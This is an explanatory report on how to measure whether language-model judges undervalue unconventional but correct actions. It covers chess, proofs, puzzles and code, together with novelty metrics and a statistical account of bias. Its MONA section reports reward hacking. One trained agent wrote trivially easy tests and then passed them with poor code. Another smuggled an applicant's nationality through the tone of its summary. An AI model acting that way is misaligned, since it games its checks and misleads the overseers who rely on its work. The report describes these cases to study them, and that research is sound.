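# Measuring whether language-model judges undervalue unconventional but effective actions, using tasks with known answers

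## What is being tested, and why must the true value be known?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. Developers use these models both to do work and to grade it. One model writes an answer, a program or a plan, and a second model, the judge, scores it. The scores determine which of two systems ranks higher in a comparison and, in some training methods, what the graded system learns.

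When a language-model judge gives a low score to an action that looks strange, the action may be bad, or it may be good and marked down because few people would have tried it. Distinguishing these cases requires a second measurement of the same action from a source that does not depend on the judge, such as a chess engine or a set of tests that a program must pass. In this report, the result of that measurement is the action's true value, and an action is unconventional if some stated group, such as human chess players, would rarely choose it in that situation. The question is whether judges score unconventional actions lower than conventional ones of the same true value. No study known so far has run that comparison in full, so most of the evidence comes from experiments that researchers built for other purposes.

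### What a judge does

The practice is usually called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model), a name that comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). *From Generation to Judgment*, a later survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), writes the judge as a function, $R = J(C_1, \ldots, C_n)$, where $J$ is the judging model, the $C$s are the candidates and $R$ is the verdict. With one candidate, the judge returns a score, which has only two possible values if the judge is accepting or rejecting a proof. With two or more candidates, the judge can rank them or pick the best. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of systems, while single scores can miss small differences and may shift if the judge model changes.

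GPT-4, the strongest judge in that 2023 study, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. That is a good result for a judge meant to stand in for human raters, but it can't be used to tell whether the judge undervalues unconventional actions. People may undervalue them too, and a judge that matched human preferences perfectly would then make the same mistake.

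The same study found that GPT-4 sometimes misgraded problems it could solve. On ten mathematics questions, each shown twice with its two answers in opposite orders, it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 judgements. Prompting it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut them to 3. The model is old and the sample tiny, so the rates mean little for current judges. The method is still instructive because the researchers could not have counted these failures without known answers.

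Some biases can be measured without knowing which answer is better. To measure position bias, the tendency to favour whichever answer comes first, Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two answers and asked again. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases. Since the answers had not changed, every changed verdict was an error, whichever answer was better. Bias against novelty cannot be measured this way, because replacing an odd chess move with an ordinary one produces a different move with its own value. Zheng and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to find out whether judges favour their own writing, because they could not easily restyle an answer to resemble another model's without changing its quality. Experimenters who cannot hold quality fixed need to measure it instead.

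### Move 37

The standard example of a good action that experts took for a mistake comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge, farther in than players normally make that move. DeepMind's chief executive recalls that professional commentators at first thought it was an error (Hassabis, 2026, *From games to biology and beyond*). He calls the move decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where it was needed.

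Later Go programs support part of this account. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, a newer program, and reported that KataGo would have made one exchange of stones first and then played the same move. But in a LessWrong discussion, *what was so great about move 37*, KataGo's main developer writes that although the move surprised professionals, stronger modern programs' evaluations of the position change little around it, and those programs rate other moves as about equally good. This deserves more weight than the word "decisive" in judging the move's value, because it rests on evaluations by stronger programs than the one that played the move.

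So move 37 is still a sound example of experts misjudging a good action, though not of a uniquely brilliant one. A judge would have been about right to score it level with the best conventional alternatives. Scoring it far above them would have meant overvaluing it for being unusual.

Winning the game could not have settled the matter either, because the result depends on every move both sides made. AlphaGo won the fifth game after an early move that, according to Hassabis (2016) in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, "looked like a mistake, but could have been a creative and effective new move". The win did not show which it was. Determining that requires an evaluation of that one move by something that plays better than the people puzzled by it.

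### Why undervaluation matters in training

When a judge is used only to compare finished systems, the damage is limited to ranking a good system lower than it deserves. The judge's errors matter more when its scores are used for training.

Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually called an agent, by rewarding it for what it does. In the ordinary form, the agent learns to choose the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises its reward now plus the reward it can expect later:

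$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. High reward at the end makes the agent more likely to repeat the steps that led to it, whether or not anyone understands them. AlphaGo could find moves like move 37 this way, but an agent can also find reward hacks, which are behaviours that earn high reward although the designer would not want them.

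Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method to prevent hacks that take several steps. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The method drops the sum over later steps and puts an overseer's forecast in its place, so that the agent learns to maximise

$$r = r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the action and $r^A$ is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn plans that pay off much later, but only through steps whose usefulness the overseer predicts in advance.

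The overseer may be a person, and it may also be a language model. In the paper's programming task, where the agent first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them, a language model scored the tests. This is the point at which a judge's treatment of unconventional actions starts to shape what an agent can do. Take two actions with the same immediate reward. The conventional one has future usefulness $c$, which the overseer estimates correctly. The unconventional one has future usefulness $u$, but the overseer puts it at $u - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the novelty penalty. The agent then learns the unconventional action only if

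$$u - \delta > c$$

As a hypothetical example, if $u$ is 0.70, $c$ is 0.60 and the penalty is 0.15, the better action scores 0.55 and the agent learns the worse one. An overseer who marks every action down by the same amount does no harm because the order stays the same, so only the difference in how the overseer treats unusual and usual actions matters.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a later success can make up for low approval of an earlier action. MONA deliberately prevents this, because approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of breaking this rule in a loan-application task where the agent was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. They computed approval by letting a fixed model finish the task and scoring its decision, and the agent again passed on the nationality, this time through the tone of its summary.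 The method therefore relies on keeping approval independent of outcomes, but this also means that nothing in training corrects an overseer who undervalues a good idea. An odd step that succeeds immediately still earns its $r^I$, so the problem is with odd steps whose benefits come later, which on Hassabis's account included move 37.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained with MONA will not learn harmful strategies that nobody understands, but will also miss "incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good". They write that Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach with the method, because the move's foresight surprised humans.

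The MONA paper accepts this tradeoff because Go differs from most other work. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling strategy that wins is a good strategy. Where the reward only approximates what people want, a baffling strategy with a high reward may be a discovery, or it may be a bad strategy that the reward function scores too highly. Overseers cannot be relied on to notice such a strategy, let alone to tell whether it is good. In the programming task, the high-reward strategy was a bad one. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning wrote tests that were correct but far too easy, then passed them with poor code. It earned a high measured reward but scored low on held-out tests. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but did better on the held-out tests.

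They also think that whether the lost discoveries matter more than the avoided harms depends on how large each is and how likely an agent is to learn it. They intend MONA for future systems with abilities well beyond human level, and do not recommend it for today's systems.

This is a reasonable bargain for strategies that an overseer truly cannot follow. It does not cover an overseer who could have seen the point of an action and marked it down for looking odd. That loss comes on top, and the paper gives no estimate of it: all three of its tasks contain a harmful strategy for the agent to avoid, and none contains a strange but excellent one for the overseer to miss. (One experiment does add random noise to the approval, which is a different error from a penalty aimed at unusual actions.)

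The size of the extra loss will depend partly on the overseer's instructions. Under the strictest version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task in their own way, so the rule itself favours conventional actions. Under the version they expect to suit many cases, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task. They would also let the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it, though this gives the agent more opportunity to sway the overseer.

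### Where the true value comes from

Most of the work that people hand to judges has no answer key. No instrument measures the worth of a business plan on the day someone writes it. A test of judges therefore has to use verifiable domains, kinds of task in which something other than a judge's opinion can establish how good an action is. Four of them carry most of the evidence:

- In chess, an engine, a program that searches many moves ahead and plays better than any human, assigns a value to the position that each move leads to.
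- For mathematical proofs in a formal language, a proof checker confirms mechanically that every step follows from what came before.
- For solved puzzles, the true value comes from a known solution or from an exact solver, a program that works out the perfect line of play.
- For code, a computer runs the program on a set of test inputs and compares the output with the correct output.

These sources differ in how much they guarantee. An exact solver gives the correct answer, while an engine gives a very good estimate. Go has both, so the two can be compared. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) used an exact solver to label a collection of endgame puzzles with perfect solutions, and Husna (2024), in a thesis on the same program, reports that KataGo, though strong, had difficulty against the solver. Tests for code check only the inputs they contain, as the agent with the too-easy tests showed. An imperfect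 source can still be used to check a judge if it is much more reliable than the judge and its errors do not fall mainly on the unusual actions.

### Recognising novelty and valuing it

When the commentators in Seoul saw AlphaGo's move 37, they correctly judged that a professional would not play there, but they wrongly concluded that the move was a mistake. A language-model judge could likewise be excellent at recognising original work and poor at valuing it. Discussions of AI and creativity often confuse these abilities, and treat evidence that a model can tell original work from routine work as evidence that it values original work correctly.

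How unconventional a move is depends on whose play it is compared with. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, as did Lee Sedol's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. KataGo's developer reports that a recent version of its network, before any search, gives move 37 a probability of about 25%. The move's quality has not changed since 2016, even though it is far less unusual by the newer network's standards.

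Ordinary judging instructions do not mention novelty. The survey by Li and colleagues sorts what judges assess into six attributes (helpfulness, safety and security, reliability, relevance, logic and overall quality), and novelty is not among them. If novelty affects a score, the effect is hidden in a number meant to measure something else.

Novelty is easy to confuse with low value because it does carry some information about value. When AlphaGo chose move 37, the board had about 325 empty points, and most of those that no professional would have considered were bad places to play. A judge given only the rarity of each move would therefore be right to rate rare moves lower. To find out whether a judge underrates rare actions by more than their rarity justifies, an experimenter needs separate measures of how good each action is and how rarely the chosen reference group would have picked it.

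## How can the novelty of an action be measured?

A novelty score measures how unconventional an action is. Researchers can get one by counting how often people choose the action, computing how improbable its text is under a language model, comparing it with other solutions to the same problem, or asking experts. These methods can rate the same action differently because each uses a different standard of what is usual.

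### Rarity among human choices

In chess, the most direct score starts from the probability $p$ that a player in the reference group would choose the move:

$$\text{novelty} = -\log p(\text{move} \mid \text{position, group})$$

Natural logarithms give the score in nats. A move that everyone plays scores 0, and each halving of the probability adds 0.69. Suppose an engine gives two moves in a position the same value, and 40% of players choose move A while 1% choose move B. Move A scores $-\ln 0.40 = 0.92$ nats and move B scores $-\ln 0.01 = 4.61$. The gap of 3.69 nats means B is 40 times rarer. If a judge rates B below A, the engine's values don't justify the lower rating.

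The simplest source for $p$ is a database of games. If 300 recorded games reached the position and three players chose B, the estimate is 1%. Counting works in the opening, where thousands of games pass through the same positions, but most later positions have occurred only once. Even with 100 games on record, a move that 1% of players choose would not appear in the record 37% of the time, and a count of zero gives an infinite score. A model that has learned from similar positions can estimate $p$ when there are too few games to count.

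Maia is the standard model of this kind. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used the neural network design of AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing itself, but trained it on human games from the website Lichess. They trained the network to predict the move the human made instead of the best move. They also removed AlphaZero's search, because it made the predictions worse. Maia uses the position and the 12 half-moves before it to assign a probability to each possible move. The team trained nine networks, one for each 100-point band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each.

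The usual test of a model that predicts human chess moves is how often its most probable move is the one the human played. Maia's accuracy ranged from 46% to just under 53%, depending on the network and the players. The accuracy of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, was 33 to 41%. Even if an engine predicted human moves better, it would be a bad source of novelty scores because the experiment already uses it to determine the true value of moves.

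Later models predict human moves more accurately. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as input, and raised average accuracy from 51.4% to 53.3% on the original test games. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and tested it against earlier models on 884,049 positions from fast online games. The original Maia scored 51.6%, Maia-2 52.0%, a larger rival called Allie 55.7% and Maia-3 57.1%. *Matilda* (2026), which builds on Maia-3, describes it as the most accurate predictor of human moves and names a human-imitation network for KataGo as the counterpart in Go. In its *Maia-2* code repository, CSSLab recommends Maia-3 for new projects.

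The comparison by Monroe and colleagues also includes GPT-3.5, an old general-purpose language model, which reached 53.7%. The comparison was uneven because GPT-3.5 received the earlier moves of each game as input and Maia-2 did not. A language model can evidently hold a good deal of information about which moves people usually play, and a judge would need that information to mark down unusual moves.

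### What a weak predictor does to the score

No predictor will get near 100% accuracy, since the same player may choose differently in the same position on another day. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how well a model can score novelty, because it depends only on the move the model rates most likely, while the score for an unusual move depends on the small probability the model gives that move. If the move's true rate is 1% and the model estimates 0.1%, the score is 6.91 nats instead of 4.61. If the model estimates 3%, the score is 3.51.

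Perplexity measures the quality of a model's probabilities more directly than accuracy does. It is the exponential of the average $-\log p$ over the moves people actually played, so a model scores worse (higher) if it gave those moves tiny probabilities. Tang and colleagues report a perplexity of 4.07 for Maia-2, against 4.67 for the best of the original networks. Maia-2's average uncertainty was therefore about the same as that of a choice among four equally likely moves. A more accurate model does not always give better probabilities. In *UniMaia* (2026), one version of a move predictor was slightly less accurate than another on its top choice but often did better on a measure that uses the whole set of probabilities.

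*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) plots accuracy against the probability that Maia and related models gave their top move. An experimenter studying novelty should run a similar check on unlikely moves, by gathering all the moves to which the model gave about 1% and checking whether people played roughly one in a hundred of them.

Errors in the score tend to hide a novelty penalty. Suppose the experimenter estimates how many points a judge takes off per nat of novelty, and the measured score is the true score plus unrelated error. The estimate then shrinks by the factor

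$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true score})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true score}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the variance of the error in the novelty scores is half that of the true scores, the estimated penalty for novelty will be only two thirds of the real one. A study that measures novelty poorly could therefore report little or no bias in a judge that is substantially biased.

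A move's score also depends on the rating of the players used as the reference group. When Tang and colleagues changed only the rating of the player to move, Maia-2's predicted move changed in up to 22% of cases, so a score is hard to interpret without the rating. The original Maia's nine networks were trained independently, so a move's score can jump between neighbouring rating bands for reasons unrelated to the players. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in only about 1% of positions under these networks, compared with 27% under Maia-2. However, Maia-2 puts everyone rated above 2000 into one group, so it cannot distinguish a move that strong amateurs avoid from one that would surprise a grandmaster.

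### Rarity and difficulty

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia predicted good moves more easily than bad ones, and Tang and colleagues found the same for Maia-2. Among all the moves in a game, rare ones therefore tend to be worse. Comparing moves of equal engine value controls for this, but a sound move that only 1% of players choose may be rare because its benefit appears only eight moves later. A judge that cannot calculate that far ahead will give the move a low score because of weakness at chess, not bias against unusual moves. Maia-3 may make this problem worse because it was trained on blitz games, in which players miss moves they would find with more time.

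Player ratings can partly separate unconventional moves from difficult ones. In about 22% of positions, Maia-2 predicts an inferior move for weaker players and the best move for everyone above some rating. A good move that is rare among players rated 1100 but common among those rated 2000 is mostly a difficult one. A good move that is rare at every rating is a better candidate for an unconventional move, although it may be too hard for everyone in the data.

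### Surprisal of the text

Proofs and programs have no equivalent of Maia. The number of possible proofs is unlimited, and nobody has a record of millions of people choosing among them. What the experimenter does have is the text, and a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The average surprisal of a text with tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ is

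$$S = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The model that supplies the probabilities is called the reader. Suppose it gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. Their surprisals are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.22 nats, which add up to 4.61, the same as for the 1% chess move. Because the total grows with every token added, researchers usually report the average, which is 1.15 nats here.

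The formula includes the prompt because leaving it out makes short texts look more novel than they are. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) first scored short stories without the prompt, and a story consisting of the single word "Silence" scored 6.2 nats per token. The opening tokens of any text are hard to predict when nothing indicates the subject, and a short text has few later tokens to bring the average down. Suppose the first three tokens always score 6 nats each and all later ones 2 nats. A text of five tokens then averages 4.4 nats and a text of 200 tokens averages 2.06, although neither is stranger than the other. An experiment on proofs that omitted the prompt would label the short ones as novel.

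Nik Khah and Bahreini placed the writing prompt in front of the story and averaged over the story's tokens only. When they later analyzed how judges chose between stories, they also held length fixed, a sensible precaution because length itself may affect judges' choices.

What surprisal measures depends on which model computes it. Nik Khah and Bahreini studied stories written by models from successive training stages of two families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. For an outside measure, they computed each story's surprisal under the other family's base model, which had not been trained as an assistant. For a measure within the same family, they subtracted the story's surprisal under the family's base model from its surprisal under the fully trained model. A negative result means that training made such text more predictable to the model.

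The two measures moved in opposite directions between two stages of OLMo-2's training. For the outside reader, surprisal went from 9.2% below that of the base model's stories to 7.0% below, so the stories became slightly less predictable. On the own-family measure they became much more familiar, from −0.121 to −0.567 nats per token. An experimenter who wants to know whether a solution is unusual in general should use an outside reader. Someone who suspects that a judge marks down whatever is unfamiliar to that judge needs a reader from the judge's own family, and should keep in mind that any model gives high probabilities to text it wrote itself. (In this study, training moved the judges' preferences very little toward predictable stories.)

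Surprisal is a weak guide to whether a mathematical solution is original. *CLAWS* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tried to sort solutions written by five mathematical language models into wrong, typical and creative ones. Perplexity did worse than the paper's own method, which uses the share of attention that the model gave to each part of its prompt while writing. The labels should be treated with caution, because two language models supplied them, and a solution that both accepted as correct counted as creative if either called it creative. A test of judges could not use such labels as true values.

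### Unusual wording and unusual strategy

Surprisal depends on how a solution is worded, so a routine method written in unusual prose can have high surprisal. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines this difference between method and wording in mathematics. It counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem, or in viewpoint, such as coordinates versus classical geometry. Annotators with engineering backgrounds applied this definition to 80 pairs of solutions, with two people judging each pair, and agreed on 80% of the pairs.

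Two common measures of textual difference, one based on shared pairs of adjacent words and one on numerical representations of meaning, often contradicted the human labels. In one case, two solutions used the same argument from the discriminant of a quadratic but different algebra, and both measures rated them as more different than two solutions with different arguments but similar notation. One cause is that correct solutions share a lot of text whatever their method, because they restate the problem, set up the same quantities and format the answer. The other is rewording that leaves the approach unchanged. When Lee and colleagues had a model paraphrase solutions in this way, light changes such as writing $y = mx + b$ as $mx - y + b = 0$ were enough to make same-approach pairs score as more different than pairs with different approaches.

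Solutions can become more varied in their text while becoming less varied in their approach. During a small model's training with a reward for varied text, the average number of different approaches in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.52.

### Comparing solution methods

Researchers measure the novelty of the strategy itself by grouping solutions by method and counting the solutions in each group. In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate eight attempts at a problem and have a language model cluster them by their central idea, ignoring variable names, rearranged algebra and length. They use the cluster sizes to give rare correct solutions more weight in training, but the sizes can also be used to calculate a novelty score, which is $-\log(f/K)$ for a method shared by $f$ of $K$ attempts.

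Their example is $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$. Two attempts that use the quadratic formula count as the same method even if one shows more steps, while factoring into $(x-2)(x-3)$ is a different method. If seven attempts use the formula and one factors, the formula scores 0.13 nats and factoring scores 2.08. Many school pupils would factor first, so this kind of score measures how rare a method is for the model that produced the attempts. The number of attempts also limits the score. With eight attempts the maximum is 2.08, and reaching 4.61 takes at least a hundred.

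Researchers can choose how finely to divide the methods. *Poly-EPO* (2026) instructs its clustering model to consider the techniques at key intermediate steps as well as the overall plan. This can split a group that Hu and colleagues would keep whole, making each part look rarer. For programs, *DivAlgo* (2026) grades the difference between each pair instead of using a single cut-off. The difference is strong if the programming paradigms differ, medium if only the techniques differ, and weak if only the data structures differ; otherwise the pair counts as identical. For example, a program that only replaced a list with a lookup table would be weakly different from the original.

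Clustering models are fairly reliable but far from perfect. GPT-5.2 matched the human labels of Lee and colleagues 85% of the time, and disagreed on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators were unanimous. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), two models grouped the same summaries of solutions, and their agreement was 0.72, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that summarising each solution before clustering makes the groups more consistent. Even so, the clustering model should be different from the judge under test. If the same model did both jobs and mistook an unusual method for the standard one, it would put the solution in the wrong group and might misgrade it for the same reason. The experimenter would then not see that an unusual solution had received a low score.

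A related procedure checks whether a new solution differs from every solution on a list of known ones. *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) uses the first $k$ solutions that competitors uploaded to a website as its list. Early uploads are often the most common methods, so a larger $k$ makes the test harder.

A flaw in this measure is that a solution can be missing from the list without being rare. One problem that Kim and colleagues reproduce asks for the largest power of 2 that divides $13^4 - 11^4$. Both listed solutions factor a difference of squares, so they arguably use the same method. Expanding $(12+1)^4 - (12-1)^4$ gives $8 \cdot 12 \cdot 145$ and the same answer, 32. This solution would be new to the list, but it is ordinary school algebra.

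### Expert labels

Chess annotators write "!!" after a move they consider brilliant. The mark draws on knowledge that no formula contains, and it suits research on what players admire. But it is a seriously flawed measure of novelty, because annotators award it for quality as well as surprise. In the example of two equally good moves, the marks might order the moves correctly, with B earning "!!" and A nothing. But an unusual blunder and a common one both get "??", so the marks can't identify unusual bad moves. A test needs those moves to tell whether a judge penalizes novelty or only errors.

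The label also depends on when the expert gives it. Commentators who at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake would probably not have labeled it brilliant at the time. Experts also don't always base their judgments on rarity. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) lists expressions that professional writers judged creative even though their perplexity was about 1.5 standard deviations below average.

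### Which measures to report

A study should report at least two measures of novelty, one for the action and one for the text that presents it to the judge. For chess, these could be the move's rarity under Maia-3 at a stated rating and the surprisal of any written explanation of the move. For proofs and programs, they could be the size of the method's cluster and the text's surprisal under a separate language model.

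Unusual wording and unusual strategy need separate measures because the remedies differ. If low scores follow unusual wording, an experimenter can rewrite the solution in a conventional style before the judge sees it, but this will not help if they follow unusual strategy in ordinary wording. With only one measure, the experimenter cannot tell which is happening. Two measures will not separate them either if every unusual strategy in the sample is also unusually worded, so the sample needs ordinary methods in unusual wording and unusual methods in ordinary wording. The paraphrasing procedure of Lee and colleagues could supply both, provided that a proof checker or test suite confirms that each rewritten solution still works.

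## How is the test designed, and what counts as bias?

The experimenter starts with a set of situations, such as chess positions or programming problems, and collects several possible actions for each. Each action gets a novelty score and a true value, and the experimenter sorts the actions into four groups by whether each number is high or low. The judge then scores each action without seeing either number.

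| | Conventional | Unconventional |
|---|---|---|
| Good | A standard solution that works | A rare solution that works |
| Bad | A common mistake | A rare solution that fails |

All four cells should draw on the same situations. If the conventional moves came from quiet chess positions and the unconventional ones from complicated positions, the judge might score the unconventional moves lower only because complicated positions are hard to assess. Few situations offer all four kinds of action, so an experimenter would use situations that offer at least two and compare scores within each one.

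A judge with a novelty penalty scores good unconventional actions lower than good conventional ones. The test also needs bad actions of both kinds, because without them a judge that praises everything unconventional would look unbiased. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to good conventional actions, 0.2 to bad conventional ones and 0.9 to anything unconventional. Its scores for the two kinds of good action match, but the 0.9 it gives bad unconventional actions shows that it isn't assessing whether unconventional actions are good.

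Something like this happened when Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took correct and incorrect programs that people had written for programming contests and replaced the variable names with random letters, so that "total_sum" might become "zhVMfD". With random names, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate rose from 64.2% to 73.0% for correct Python programs and from 19.3% to 31.0% for incorrect ones. The judge had become more lenient, but no better at telling good programs from bad. If the test had included only correct programs, this leniency would have looked like an improvement in recognising good code.

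In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for unknown biases in judges. Their list includes a "novelty bias", a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. To test each suspected bias, they rewrote the wrong answer in every pair and checked whether the judge made more mistakes. They never rewrote the correct answers, so the test can't show how these judges treat unusual but correct answers. They also counted a bias as confirmed if the error rate rose at all, so the result is weak evidence even for overvaluation.

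Very lenient judges cause a different problem. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations* reports that 14 language models grading feedback on 366 faulty student programs accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge that rejects under 4% of good work can hardly reject good unconventional work more often than good conventional work. A judge with these rates could still look accurate overall, since it would be right about 89% of the time if 90% of the feedback were valid.

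### Three estimators of the penalty

The most direct estimator uses pairs of actions from the same situation with the same true value, or values so close that the difference doesn't matter. Let $s_i^C$ be the judge's score for the conventional action in pair $i$ and $s_i^U$ its score for the unconventional one. Over $n$ pairs, the estimated penalty is

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^C - s_i^U\right)$$

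A positive result means that the judge scored unconventional actions lower. The two actions in each pair should be close in value, because both being good is not enough. If the conventional moves in the sample were clearly winning and the unconventional ones only slightly better than the alternatives, an accurate judge would give them different scores.

Matching discards every action that has no partner. A regression can use them all:

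$$\text{score} = a + c\cdot\text{value} + b\cdot\text{novelty} + \text{controls}$$

The coefficient $b$ is the change in score for each extra nat of novelty when value stays the same. The two equally good chess moves in the earlier example differ by 3.69 nats of novelty, so if $b$ is −0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rarer move scores 0.18 lower. Each situation has its own $a$, so $b$ reflects only differences between actions in the same situation. Adding the product of value and novelty lets the novelty penalty differ between good and bad actions.

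If unconventional actions are usually worse, random error in the true values can make $b$ negative even when the judge is unbiased, because the regression corrects for only part of the real differences in value and attributes some of the rest to novelty. Error in the novelty scores has the opposite effect, as shown earlier.

For judges that only accept or reject, the natural measure is the gap in false-negative rates:

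$$\text{gap} = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{good, unconventional}) - P(\text{reject} \mid \text{good, conventional})$$

A study that reports this gap should also report the corresponding gap in false-positive rates, because a judge can avoid false negatives by accepting nearly everything.

### A calibrated judge that fails all three

Suppose 60% of the conventional actions in some domain are good but only 20% of the unconventional ones are. A judge first rates each action as good or bad, and this rating is right 80% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, conventional or unconventional. The judge then combines the rating with the base rate for that type of action to estimate the probability that the action is good.

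Of 100 conventional actions, 60 are good and 40 are bad. The judge forms a favourable impression of 80% of the good ones (48) and 20% of the bad ones (8). An action that makes a favourable impression is therefore good with probability $48/56 = 0.857$, which is the judge's estimate. The other 12 good actions and 32 bad ones make an unfavourable impression, so the judge's estimate for those is $12/44 = 0.273$. The table gives the same calculation for both groups.

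| Group | Impression | Good actions | Bad actions | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Favourable | 48 | 8 | 0.857 |
| Conventional | Unfavourable | 12 | 32 | 0.273 |
| Unconventional | Favourable | 16 | 16 | 0.500 |
| Unconventional | Unfavourable | 4 | 64 | 0.059 |

The judge's mean estimates for the actions that are truly good are

$$\text{conventional:}\quad 0.8 \times 0.857 + 0.2 \times 0.273 = 0.74$$

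$$\text{unconventional:}\quad 0.8 \times 0.500 + 0.2 \times 0.059 = 0.41$$

Matched pairs of good actions would therefore show a penalty of 0.33. A regression on equal numbers of items from the four cells, with novelty coded as 0 or 1, would give $b = -0.29$. The false-negative gap would depend on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.45, the judge rejects 20% of the good actions in each group, so the gap is zero. With a pass mark of 0.55, it still rejects 20% of the good conventional actions but rejects all of the good unconventional ones, so the gap is 80 percentage points. Experimenters should collect graded scores where possible, because a single accept-or-reject threshold can hide or exaggerate a large difference.

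Yet this judge is perfectly calibrated. Half of the actions it rates 0.50 are good, as are 85.7% of those it rates 0.857. It assesses unconventional actions as accurately as conventional ones and does not mark them down for being unconventional. The whole difference arises because good actions are rarer among the unconventional ones and the judge cannot identify which actions are good.

### Two definitions of bias

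The disagreement comes from asking different questions. One is whether equally good actions get equal scores, which this section calls balance. The other is whether actions with the same score are equally good, which is calibration within each group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan studied this conflict in decisions about people in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). One of their cases was COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate a defendant's risk of being arrested again. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled African-American defendants as higher-risk more often than it did white defendants, while defenders showed that its estimates were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both claims could be true, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no scoring method can satisfy both calibration and balance unless the groups have equal base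 rates or the scores predict perfectly.

The reason takes two lines of algebra. Let $\pi$ be the share of good actions in a group, $x$ the mean score of its good actions and $y$ the mean score of its bad ones. If the judge is calibrated, its average score for the group equals the share that is good:

$$\pi x + (1-\pi)y = \pi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}(1-x)$$

Balance requires $x$ and $y$ to be the same for conventional and unconventional actions. When the two groups have different values of $\pi$, a calibrated judge can meet this requirement only if $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, meaning it never makes a mistake. A calibrated judge that makes mistakes will therefore fail a test of balance wherever unconventional actions are usually worse.

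Two ways of measuring a language-model judge's bias can give opposite impressions. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked judges to compare their own answers with other models' answers on tasks with known solutions. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, the largest Qwen2.5 model was right in nearly 97% of the cases where it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model's own answer was seldom the wrong one. Its preference for itself would seem justified from the first figure alone but seriously biased from the second.

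Balance matters more when the judge is used to train an agent, because the agent receives a score for each action it takes. In the worked example, a judge choosing between a good unconventional action and a bad conventional one is correct only when it has a favourable impression of the first and an unfavourable impression of the second, which happens $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the time. It is correct 96% of the time when the good action is conventional and the bad one is unconventional. An agent that learns from these choices will often learn to avoid unconventional actions that work, even though the judge has made the best possible use of its information. Missing such an action may also do more harm in training than in a single decision, since an agent can reuse a good method many times.

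To call the judge irrational, an experimenter needs evidence against calibration. One way to look for it is to turn the regression around:

$$\text{value} = \alpha + \beta\cdot\text{score} + \gamma\cdot\text{novelty}$$

For the judge in the example, $\gamma$ is zero because, once its estimate is known, novelty adds no information about whether the action is good. If another judge formed the same impressions but rated the favourable unconventional actions 0.35 instead of 0.50, half of the actions it rated 0.35 would be good. Then $\gamma$ would be positive, and the judge would be penalising novelty more than the evidence justifies.

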